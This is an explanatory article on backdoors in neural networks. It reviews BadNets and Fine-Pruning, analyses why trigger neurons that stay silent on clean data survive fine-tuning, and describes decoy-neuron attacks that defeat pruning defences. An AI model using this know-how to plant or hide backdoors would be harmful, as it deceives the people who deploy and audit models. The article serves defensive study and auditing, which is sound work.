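# Backdoors in neurons that stay silent on clean inputs

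## Why clean data cannot reveal what a silent neuron does

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network behaves normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road-sign classifier that works correctly until someone puts a particular sticker on a stop sign, which makes it label the sign as a speed limit.

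Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. They typically run the model on some held-out examples and accept it if its accuracy reaches a target. An attacker who wants the model accepted must therefore keep that accuracy up, and a user who checks only accuracy might not notice the backdoor.

Researchers therefore describe a backdoor with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the network handles correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker chose. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, uses both. It lists poisoned training data, malicious code and direct changes to the model's weights as ways to insert a backdoor. The buyer's test measures only clean accuracy, because measuring the attack success rate requires the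 trigger, which the buyer does not have.

An auditor, someone who examines a model to judge whether it is safe to use, can also look inside it. In a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. This suggested an easy defence, deleting the neurons that stay silent on clean data. Whether that is a good idea depends on what their silence implies, which we can largely work out with a little algebra.

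### What a neuron computes

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list, and each hidden unit that produces one of those numbers is a neuron. (In the convolutional layers of image classifiers, which slide small filters across the picture, one output channel counts as one neuron.) A neuron multiplies its inputs a by its incoming weights w, adds a constant b called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The commonest choice in the early backdoor experiments was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

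z = w·a + b,  h = max(0, z)

The next layer receives h multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weights v. So w and b determine when the neuron fires, and v determines how it then affects the next layer.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. In practice, a neuron is labelled dormant if it was silent, or nearly silent, on a particular sample of clean inputs, so it may still activate on other inputs.

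Training adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples. At each step, the training software computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process for a trained network on a small dataset. Pruning removes neurons from a trained network, usually by setting their weights to zero.

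### The argument from zero

If a neuron's z is negative on every input in a clean sample, its output h is zero on all of them, and the next layer receives v × 0 = 0 for any v. Someone could therefore replace the outgoing weights with any other numbers without changing any of the network's outputs on that sample. Accuracy and any other statistic an auditor might compute from those outputs would stay the same.

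Clean training has no grip on the neuron either. Write g for the rate at which the loss changes with the signal arriving at the next layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for v is g × h, which is zero because h is zero. The gradient for w is g × v × a × (the slope of the ReLU at z), and the slope is zero wherever z is negative; the bias gets the same expression without the a. Every term is zero on every example, so adding more clean examples of this kind only adds more zeros. (At z = 0 exactly the ReLU has no slope, and software substitutes some fixed value between 0 and 1, as *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes. The argument is safest for strictly negative z.)

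Liu and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why fine-tuning on clean data often fails against backdoors. A backdoored network's accuracy on clean inputs does not depend on the weights of neurons that are dormant on those inputs, so nothing in fine-tuning pushes those weights to change.

If the attacker trains on triggered examples, the neuron fires on them, so h is positive and the gradients are no longer zero. Ordinary training can therefore build a response to the trigger that training on clean data will not remove.

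### A trigger pixel

A network small enough to check by hand shows the whole effect. It has two inputs. One is an ordinary feature x between 0 and 1, and the other is the brightness t of a pixel in the corner of the image, which is 0 in every clean picture. There is one hidden neuron,

h = max(0, 2t − 1),

and the network's score is

score = (1 − 2x) + v·h.

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. We can compare two versions of the network, one with v = 0 and one with v = −5.

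| x | t | h | score if v = 0 | score if v = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −4.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −5.6 |

On clean inputs t is 0, so 2t − 1 is −1, h is 0, and the two versions agree for every x. They therefore have the same accuracy on any clean test set. With the pixel fully lit, the second version gives a score of −4 or lower for every x, so it assigns every triggered picture to class B. If class B is the attacker's target, the attack success rate is 100%.

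Varying the pixel a little would not help the auditor much. The neuron stays at zero until t passes 0.5, so the two networks would still give identical outputs on a test set with some faint light in that corner. Pruning the neuron, however, sets v to 0, which turns the backdoored version into the harmless one without reducing clean accuracy.

In this toy case, anyone can read the weight of −5 and see what it does. The argument from zero applies only to outputs and gradients on clean data, so it may still be possible to learn something from the weights themselves. In a real network, though, a neuron's inputs are mostly the outputs of hundreds or thousands of earlier neurons, and none of them is labeled as the corner pixel.

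### What the argument leaves open

Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero whether or not the neuron fires. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, worked out its effect in ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. If a neuron is strictly inactive on every training input, its strength (the size of the outgoing weight times the length of the vector of incoming weight and bias) shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is the decay coefficient and t, for this formula only, is training time. The direction of the incoming vector stays fixed, so the trigger-pixel neuron keeps its threshold at a brightness of 0.5 while its effect at full brightness fades from −5 towards zero. The effect must shrink by 88% before the trigger stops flipping the picture with x = 0.2, which takes a long time at fine-tuning speeds. With plain gradient descent,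 a decay coefficient of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps would remove about 0.2%.

A silent neuron can also start firing during clean training. Unless it is in the first layer, its inputs are the outputs of other neurons, and clean training does change those. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) describe the inactive region as a trap, because an inactive neuron's own weights receive zero or tiny gradients, so it recovers only if the boundary between firing and silence shifts. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier from scratch, many neurons went silent early and suddenly, and very few fired again. Fine-tuning a backdoored network is a different setting, but the mechanism is the same. Suppose that t in the toy network were the output of an earlier neuron, and that fine-tuning pushed it up to 0.7 on some clean picture. Then h would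 be 0.4 and the score would drop by 2. This would probably produce an error, which would lead the next training step to change v.

Some training methods reactivate neurons more directly. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) studies a penalty that keeps a layer's weight vectors close to unit length and at right angles to one another. Because the penalty acts on the weights, it can rotate a dead ReLU neuron's weight vector until the neuron fires again, but this is not guaranteed.

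Zero gradients keep clean fine-tuning from changing the silent neuron, but the backdoor also depends on the rest of the network, which fine-tuning can change. If fine-tuning made the toy network more confident, so that its ordinary score became 10 × (1 − 2x), the triggered score at x = 0.2 would be 6 − 5 = 1. The picture would then stay in class A despite the trigger, even though the neuron had not changed.

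Auditors' measurements also don't establish the argument's premise that a neuron is silent on all clean inputs. The pruning defence that Liu and colleagues tested ranks neurons by their average activation on clean inputs. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, an average of exactly zero means the neuron was silent on the entire sample, but a low average above zero means it fired at least once. A neuron that outputs 5 on one clean image in ten thousand and zero on the rest averages 0.0005, which would put it near the bottom of most rankings, yet its weights affect that image's score and receive a gradient from it. Sample size also matters, because a small sample can miss such rare activations. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define an inactive neuron as one that outputs zero on the whole training set, but to save time their pruning method checks 512 training examples by default. That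 is reasonable for making a network smaller, where a wrong deletion reduces accuracy slightly, but it is weak evidence that a neuron can never fire.

Given so many gaps, fine-tuning's mixed record is unsurprising. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks on clean data without pruning them first. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 92% on traffic signs, from 77% to 44% on spoken digits, and from 100% to zero on faces. If the face backdoor had relied entirely on neurons that stayed strictly silent, and the rest of the network had not changed, fine-tuning could not have weakened it, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. By contrast, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that after one pass of fine-tuning through clean data, 17 backdoored language models still had an average attack success rate of 99%. That fits the argument from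 zero, but it is not evidence that dormant neurons were responsible, since a backdoor can survive fine-tuning for other reasons.

### Three reasons for silence

Silent neurons are common in networks that nobody has tampered with, so a neuron's silence alone is very weak evidence of a backdoor. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta, on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from encyclopaedia articles, code, legal texts and other sources, and recorded which neurons fired. In some layers of the largest model they examined, which has 66 billion weights and biases, over 70% of the neurons never fired.

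A neuron may be silent because it never learned anything useful, or because it stopped being useful early in training and got stuck. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU language models with a mild penalty on activity. On average, over 30% of the neurons in a layer became permanently inactive, with no evident harm to performance on standard tasks.

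A neuron may also stay silent because it detects something harmless that the sample happens not to contain. In the largest model they examined, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that each respond to only a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them fires on "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", and would look dead on a test set that never mentions schools. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions in a text, whatever the words were. Voita and colleagues left open whether their dead neurons could never fire or would fire on patterns too rare to have turned up in 20 million tokens.

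In a network from an untrusted source, there is a third possibility, that the neuron detects a trigger. On clean data, such a neuron has zero output and zero gradient, just like the other two kinds. More clean data would eventually expose a rare-word detector, because the word sometimes occurs in ordinary text, but it may never expose a trigger detector, because an attacker can choose a pattern that ordinary data does not contain. A calculation that covers every permitted input, rather than a sample, can sometimes prove that a neuron never fires, so there is no need to know why it is silent.

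### Near-silence in smooth networks

Everything so far relies on the ReLU's exact zeros, but most current language models do not use the ReLU. Their usual feed-forward layer is SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted of its kind, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. SwiGLU replaces the ReLU with the SiLU, a smooth curve equal to z / (1 + e^(−z)). For large positive z this is nearly z. As z falls below zero, the output dips slightly below zero and then rises back towards it, giving −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.0005 at z = −10. It is exactly zero only at z = 0.

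Cetin and colleagues trained otherwise matching language models with ReLU and SiLU. In the SiLU version, all 5,632 neurons per layer had non-zero outputs, compared with an average of 911 in the ReLU version. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) reports the same contrast within a single model that runs two kinds of unit side by side. Exactly zero outputs made up 85.75% of the total in the squared-ReLU branch and about 0.00% in the SwiGLU branch.

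If the trigger-pixel example used a SiLU instead of a ReLU, the neuron would output −0.27 on clean pictures, and v = −5 would add about 1.3 to every clean score. This would move the picture with x = 0.8 into the wrong class, and an ordinary test would catch it. If z were −10 on clean inputs instead of −1, the addition would be about 0.002, which no accuracy test would detect. More generally, if a neuron's clean outputs never exceed a small ε in magnitude, changing an outgoing weight by d shifts the next layer's input by at most ε × d, and the gradient for that weight is at most ε times what it would be for an output of 1, so clean data constrains the neuron only very weakly.

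The auditor has to decide how small an output counts as silence. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.01 when they counted inactive neurons. SwiGLU complicates this decision because it multiplies the SiLU value by a second number computed from the same input. If that number is large, the product can matter even when the SiLU value is close to zero.

A neuron can still affect a model's output when z is negative, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole negative side of the curve as "off". In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative values of z to zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer of three language models, choosing neurons with an unusual distribution of z values. They left positive values unchanged. The models became markedly worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and doing the same to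 an equal number of randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

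## The 2017 traffic-sign experiment that found trigger-only neurons

Gu and colleagues began with a real network that closely resembles the toy network with a trigger pixel. It was a small classifier of handwritten digits, built from ReLU neurons in two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers (in which each neuron receives every output of the layer before). One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the picture, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. The researchers checked that this corner was dark in every clean picture, so that no digit would contain the trigger by accident.

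Gu and colleagues trained 90 networks with backdoors that made each one read a particular digit as another, covering every possible pair. Another network's backdoor made it read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. An honestly trained network misread 0.50% of clean digits, and the 90 single-pair networks misread between 0.45% and 0.67%, which would give a buyer no reason for suspicion. On triggered digits, the single-pair networks failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. The network that moved every digit up by one misread 0.48% of clean digits and failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.56% of triggered ones.

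Gu and colleagues then looked at the first layer, whose filters work directly on pixels, so each filter's weights can be drawn as a five-by-five-pixel picture. They drew all 16 filters for each of two networks, one for each trigger, and in both found filters that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger. They took this as a sign that deeper layers would also represent the trigger in a few dedicated neurons. Their only evidence at this point was the pictures of weights. They did not report how those filters responded to clean digits, and since a filter slides across the whole image, one tuned to a lone bright pixel might also respond a little to the end of a pen stroke.

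### Stickers on stop signs

The second system was Faster R-CNN, then a leading design for finding and labelling objects in photographs. Five convolutional layers extract features from the image, a second network proposes regions that might contain an object, and fully connected layers label each region. Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, and the detector classified each sign as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign.

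The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each on a sticker about the size of a Post-it note placed at the bottom of the sign. The researchers trained two networks for each sticker. One labeled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, and the other gave any sign with the sticker a randomly chosen wrong label.

The first kind of backdoor worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for an honest detector. The bomb network lost more on clean speed-limit signs, recognising only 76.3% of them against the honest detector's 88.3%, and a buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The backdoor did not always cause this loss. In results for a slightly different split of the data, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt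 and Garg released with their code, the bomb network did marginally better on speed limits than the honest one. In the same run, an honest detector read fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, so the stickers alone do not explain the backdoored networks' errors.

The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

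The paper gives figures for one of the random-label networks, the one with the yellow square. That network labelled 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of stickered ones. The sticker also lowered the accuracy of the detector without a backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it hides part of the sign.

### Reading the activation maps

Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters in the traffic-sign networks that were visibly dedicated to a sticker. They thought this was partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. The network might instead build up a sticker detector over several layers, starting from edges and patches of colour.

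They therefore turned to the last convolutional layer, which has 256 neurons. They averaged each neuron's output over clean images, did the same over stickered images, and took the difference:

difference = (average on triggered images) − (average on clean images)

Gu and colleagues drew each set of averages as a map in which colour shows activity. Three groups of neurons looked inactive in the clean map and active in the triggered one, so they stood out in the difference map. The researchers concluded that these neurons fire "if and only if" the sticker is present, and that the sticker does not affect the other neurons.

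A colour map is too coarse to fully support the first claim. A low average can hide occasional firing, and on the clean map's scale of 0 to about 50, a reader couldn't distinguish an average of 0.2 from zero. Similarly, a neuron with a high average over stickered images may not fire on all of them.

The second claim looks too strong. In the 2019 journal version, Gu and colleagues printed a difference map whose scale seems to run from about −20 to 40, which suggests that some neurons became much less active when the sticker appeared. That would be natural if those neurons had been responding to the part of the sign the sticker covered.

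The paper also has no matching map for a detector trained without the backdoor. Such a detector may well have neurons that respond to yellow squares, and a comparison would have helped to separate those neurons from ones the backdoor created. The maps also show only a correlation between the sticker and a neuron's activity, so even a neuron that responds only to the sticker may not contribute to the labeling error.

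An auditor with only clean images could not have drawn the difference map, which also requires triggered images. The auditor would have only the first map, in which the trigger neurons look like any other quiet neurons. Gu and colleagues still thought the quiet neurons might be a useful place to start, and suggested finding the parts of a network that never activate during validation and inspecting what they do. In 2018, Liu and colleagues tested deleting them.

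### Retraining on Swedish signs

People often adapt a downloaded network to a related task instead of training a new one. To imitate such a user, Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored US detector to sort Swedish signs into five categories. Following common practice, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged and trained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

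The resulting backdoored network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of stickered ones. A network derived in the same way from a US detector without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The sticker therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the backdoored network and 2.5 in the other, a difference of about 11 points attributable to the backdoor.

The effect varied a lot between categories. On mandatory signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 46.7%, while the honest network's fell only from 55.3% to 50.5%. On warning signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 63.5% to 40.9%, but the honest network's also fell from 68.1% to 50.8%, so the backdoor probably didn't cause most of that loss.

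New activation maps showed the same groups of neurons firing on Swedish signs with stickers. This is to be expected, because the retraining left the convolutional layers, and therefore these neurons' weights, unchanged. The test therefore cannot show whether clean training would have changed the neurons.

It is less obvious why the new fully connected layers, which had seen only clean signs, reacted to these neurons at all. The reason may be that the neurons' outgoing weights were still random, although Gu and colleagues did not test this. If a neuron stayed silent throughout retraining, its outgoing weights would have received no gradient and, weight decay aside, would have kept their initial random values. When a sticker makes the neuron fire, those weights feed an arbitrary signal into the next layer. We would expect this to make the network less accurate without steering it towards any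 particular label, and Gu and colleagues did find a moderate loss of accuracy.

The backdoor's survival also depended on reusing the old layers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a new network to imitate a backdoored network's outputs on clean photographs. The success rate of a BadNets trigger fell from about 99% to about 0.1%.

### Amplifying the trigger neurons

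Gu and colleagues then went back to the US detector, multiplied the incoming weights of the neurons in the three groups by a factor k, and repeated the Swedish retraining for each value of k.

| Swedish network | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the honest detector | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, k = 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
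| Backdoored, k = 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

At k = 100, accuracy on stickered signs was half what it was at k = 1. Gu and colleagues deliberately changed these neurons and errors on stickered signs increased, which is causal evidence that the maps could not provide.

Clean accuracy also fell, by 15.5 points in all, and beyond k = 50 clean and triggered accuracy fell at almost the same rate. The paper reports that k = 20 lowers accuracy by 3% on clean images and by more than 25% on triggered ones. The second figure is consistent with a comparison to the honest network, but clean accuracy at k = 20 is 4.4 points below that network's and 6.6 points below the backdoored network's at k = 1.

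The loss of clean accuracy is informative about how silent the neurons were. According to the journal version, Gu and colleagues multiplied the biases by k along with the weights. For a ReLU neuron and any positive k,

max(0, k(w·a + b)) = k × max(0, w·a + b)

so this multiplies every output by k, and an output of zero stays at zero. If all the selected neurons had been silent on every clean Swedish sign, clean accuracy would have stayed the same apart from random variation between training runs. Instead it fell at every step through the seven values of k that they tried, which is hard to put down to chance. At least some of these neurons probably fired on clean signs. They need not have fired much. An average output of 0.2, invisible on the map, becomes 20 at k = 100, which is comparable to strong activity elsewhere in the layer.

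The version of the paper posted online mentions scaling the incoming weights but doesn't mention the bias. Scaling the weights alone would change the point at which a neuron starts to fire. For example, the trigger-pixel neuron, max(0, 2t − 1), fires when the brightness t exceeds 0.5. Multiplying only its weight by 20 gives max(0, 40t − 1), which fires when t exceeds 0.025. If only the weights were scaled, the neurons could have been silent on clean signs until the scaling made them fire. The journal's description is more specific, so it is probably the accurate one.

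Gu and colleagues also identified the trigger neurons using US signs, then measured clean accuracy on Swedish ones. Many Swedish warning and prohibition signs have yellow backgrounds, so if the detector was the one with the yellow-square trigger, its trigger neurons may have responded to those signs.

The experiment also lacks a control that amplifies the same number of other neurons. Multiplying almost any group of neurons by 100 might damage a network. The widening gap between clean and stickered signs suggests that these neurons had a special connection with the trigger, but it does not show that the backdoor needed them. Testing that would require removing them and checking whether the backdoor stops working. Because the Swedish network had new fully connected layers, its errors are little help in explaining how the original detector misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs.

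### How few networks the finding rests on

Gu and colleagues trained more than 90 digit classifiers and six traffic-sign detectors, but they published filter pictures or activation maps for very few. The filter pictures come from two digit classifiers. The activation maps come from one US detector, backdoored with random labels, and the Swedish network derived from it. They report dedicated neurons in the traffic-sign networks in general, but show no maps for the networks that labeled stop signs as speed limits. All five triggers, two for digits and three for signs, were small patterns with a fixed appearance.

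Liu and colleagues reported similar neurons in a face-recognition network and a speech-recognition network, so the finding was not limited to road signs. But it did depend on how the attacker trained the network. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) pointed out that the evidence for separate neurons came from networks trained with one set of training settings. (Garg was an author of both earlier papers.) They varied the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and other choices, and found backdoored networks whose trigger neurons also fired on clean inputs. One was a face-recognition network with the same sunglasses trigger that Liu and colleagues used.

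They also trained a detector of German traffic signs with a Post-it trigger, much like the 2017 one. They then applied fine-pruning, which removes the neurons least active on clean inputs and fine-tunes the network on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 99.82% to 99.69%. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, found that a BadNets trigger in a classifier of small photographs still worked 72% of the time after fine-pruning. These results suggest that neither backdoor depended on the quietest neurons in the layer, which fine-pruning removes first.

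## Fine-pruning in 2018 and the backdoor that shared neurons with normal behaviour

Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons in their traffic-sign detector but did not try removing them. If a backdoor depends on neurons that stay silent on clean inputs, deleting those neurons should disable it. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2018 on three backdoored networks and proposed deleting such neurons as a defence.

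All three backdoored networks were convolutional, with ReLU neurons. Liu and colleagues trained the first to recognise the faces of 1,283 people, and its backdoor made it identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording made it output the next digit up. The third was a traffic-sign detector like the one from 2017, and a Post-it note made it output a random wrong label.

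### Pruning from the quietest neuron upwards

The pruning defence requires some clean validation data but no knowledge of the trigger. It works on one layer at a time:

1. The defender runs the network on the clean data and records the average output of every neuron in the layer.
2. The defender removes the neuron with the lowest average and measures clean accuracy again.
3. The defender keeps removing neurons in increasing order of their averages, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

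Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, because deletions in later layers have a larger effect on behaviour. The procedure takes little compute because the defender only has to run the network, not train it.

"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" reports that pruning goes through roughly three phases. The first deletions change nothing, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. The next deletions remove neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Eventually the defender removes neurons that clean inputs activate, clean accuracy drops, and the defender stops pruning.

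It is not obvious why pruning should remove the useless neurons before the trigger neurons, since the ranking cannot separate them if both are silent on clean data. The trigger neurons may have fired weakly on a few clean inputs, which would have ranked them above the completely dead ones. Or the backdoor may have had more neurons than it needed and kept working until most of them were gone. Liu and colleagues plotted the attack success rate against the fraction of neurons removed, and those curves fit either explanation.

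The backdoors failed abruptly once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed, depending on the network. In a 256-neuron layer like the speech network's, that is 174 to 210 neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value, so the deleted neurons mattered a great deal to the backdoor but very little to ordinary performance. The test does not identify individual trigger neurons, since most of the deleted neurons may have done nothing.

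A real defender cannot measure the attack success rate, so they don't know when the backdoor is gone. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by 4%. By then the attack success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% in face recognition, from 77% to 13% in speech recognition, and from 98% to 35% in traffic sign recognition.

The traffic-sign figure uses a different definition of success. The face backdoor succeeds when the network names the target person, but the sign backdoor has no target, so Liu and colleagues calculated

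attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs).

The attack success rate counts every extra error on stickered signs, whatever its cause. The yellow square alone lowered the clean 2017 detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, which would count as an attack success rate of about 9% with no backdoor. The 35% that remained after pruning is well above that, so pruning probably left some of the sign backdoor in place.

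### Decoy neurons

Pruning works only if clean and triggered inputs depend on different neurons, which isn't guaranteed. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with new backdoored versions of the same three networks, in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small group of neurons in the last convolutional layer. The other neurons in the layer were decoys, which stayed silent on both kinds of input and took no part in the backdoor. A defender who starts with the quietest neurons will delete the decoys first, which leaves the backdoor intact.

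In the face network, about 84% of the layer was dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. About 15% of the layer was active in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network, or roughly 38 and 8 of 256 neurons. Liu and colleagues argued that the decoys would not look suspicious because the same neurons are dormant in an honestly trained network.

They described the new networks as equally accurate on clean inputs. That is nearly true for faces (97.4%, against 97.8% for the ordinary backdoored network) and speech (98.8% against 99.0%), but the sign detector's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.0%, and its attack success rate fell from 99% to 90%.

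Pruning worked poorly against all three attacks. On faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the sunglasses backdoor began to fail. On speech, clean accuracy and attack success declined together. Reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 4% with the ordinary backdoor and by 55% with the new one. On traffic signs, clean accuracy dropped while the attack success rate stayed high.

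The dormant neurons in these networks were harmless. The backdoor was in neurons that were also active on clean inputs, so an auditor who examined only the dormant ones would have missed it.

### Strength and suppression

Liu and colleagues suggested two ways in which a neuron that fires on clean inputs could also signal that a trigger is present. The trigger could make the neuron fire unusually strongly, since a ReLU's output has no upper limit, or it could suppress the neuron.

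The trigger-pixel network can illustrate both with small changes. As before, x is the ordinary feature, t is the brightness of the corner pixel, and a negative score means class B, the attacker's target. A version that relies on strength is

h = max(0, x + 2t),  score = 1 − 2h

and a version that relies on suppression is

h = max(0, 2 − 2x − 2t),  score = h − 1.

When t is 0, both scores reduce to 1 − 2x, which is exactly what the harmless network gives.

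| x | t | h (strength) | score (strength) | h (suppression) | score (suppression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.2 | −3.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 | −4.6 | 0 | −1 |

With the pixel lit, both networks assign every picture to class B. Neither has a dormant neuron, because each uses its only hidden neuron to classify clean pictures. If a defender deletes that neuron from the strength version, the score is 1 for every picture, so the backdoor disappears but the classifier is useless. Deleting it from the suppression version is worse, because the score becomes −1 for every picture and the network gives the attacker's answer whether or not the trigger is present.

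Someone with triggered images could use a difference map like the one from 2017 to find either mechanism, which would appear as a large increase or a large decrease in activity.

### Pruning and then fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning on clean data to struggle against ordinary backdoors, which use dormant neurons that fine-tuning should leave unchanged. Pruning removes dormant neurons but fails when the backdoor shares neurons with normal behaviour. Fine-tuning can change these shared neurons because they fire on clean inputs and so receive gradients. Fine-pruning therefore prunes the network and then fine-tunes it, and the fine-tuning also recovers some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

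Fine-tuning also requires the defender to be able to train a network. Liu and colleagues found that it took only minutes on powerful graphics processors, while training a large network from scratch could take days.

In the table below, each cell gives clean accuracy and then the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Network and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
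| Faces, ordinary | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Faces, shared neurons | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, shared neurons | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Signs, ordinary | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Signs, shared neurons | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning against every backdoor, and it never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign result was a large improvement, although it looks weak. By the formula above, the detector with the ordinary backdoor classified about 62% of stickered signs correctly after repair, compared with less than 1% before.

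The table supports combining pruning with fine-tuning more strongly than it supports the explanation that dormancy protects a backdoor from fine-tuning. If that explanation is right, fine-tuning alone should work better against shared-neuron backdoors than against ordinary ones. It did on traffic signs, where the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 41.9% for the shared-neuron backdoor and 92.1% for the ordinary one. On speech it worked worse, with rates of 52.0% and 43.5%, and on faces there was no difference.

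One possible reason is that fine-tuning can change a neuron without necessarily changing the weights the backdoor depends on. In the strength version of the toy network, the hidden neuron fires on clean pictures, but the gradient for its weight from the trigger pixel is proportional to t, which is zero in all of them. Fine-tuning could therefore adjust the neuron's other weights without changing that one. In a deeper layer, the trigger arrives through earlier neurons that may also fire on clean inputs, so the relevant weights can change, but clean data does not specifically push them in a direction that weakens the backdoor.

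For the shared-neuron speech backdoor, the attack success rate was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. Removing strictly silent decoys before fine-tuning should make little difference, because they would not affect the network's outputs on clean or triggered inputs and would receive no gradient during fine-tuning. The most likely explanation for the gap is that pruning also removed some working neurons. Some decoys may also have started firing during fine-tuning, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

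### The defender's choice as a game

Liu and colleagues also compared the defences as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the defender gains the attacker loses. They defined the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For the speech network, the values are:

| Defender's choice | Ordinary backdoor | Shared-neuron backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

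The first entry, for example, is 0.990 − 0.435. Fine-pruning is better in both columns, so the defender should choose it whatever the attacker does. The attacker's best response is then the ordinary backdoor, which gives the defender a utility of 0.968. The matrix doesn't include pruning alone, but the earlier figures imply a utility of about 0.82 against the ordinary backdoor (95% clean accuracy minus 13% attack success).

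Liu and colleagues also argued that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should choose the ordinary backdoor. The reverse is true in their speech results, where the shared-neuron backdoor leaves the defender with a lower value. The argument holds for traffic signs, where the same subtraction gives the defender −0.064 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.453 against the shared-neuron one. For faces the choice hardly matters, because all four values are 0.977 or 0.978.

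The measure gives equal weight to a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success, though someone using the network to control access to a building would probably weigh them differently.

### The face backdoor that fine-tuning removed

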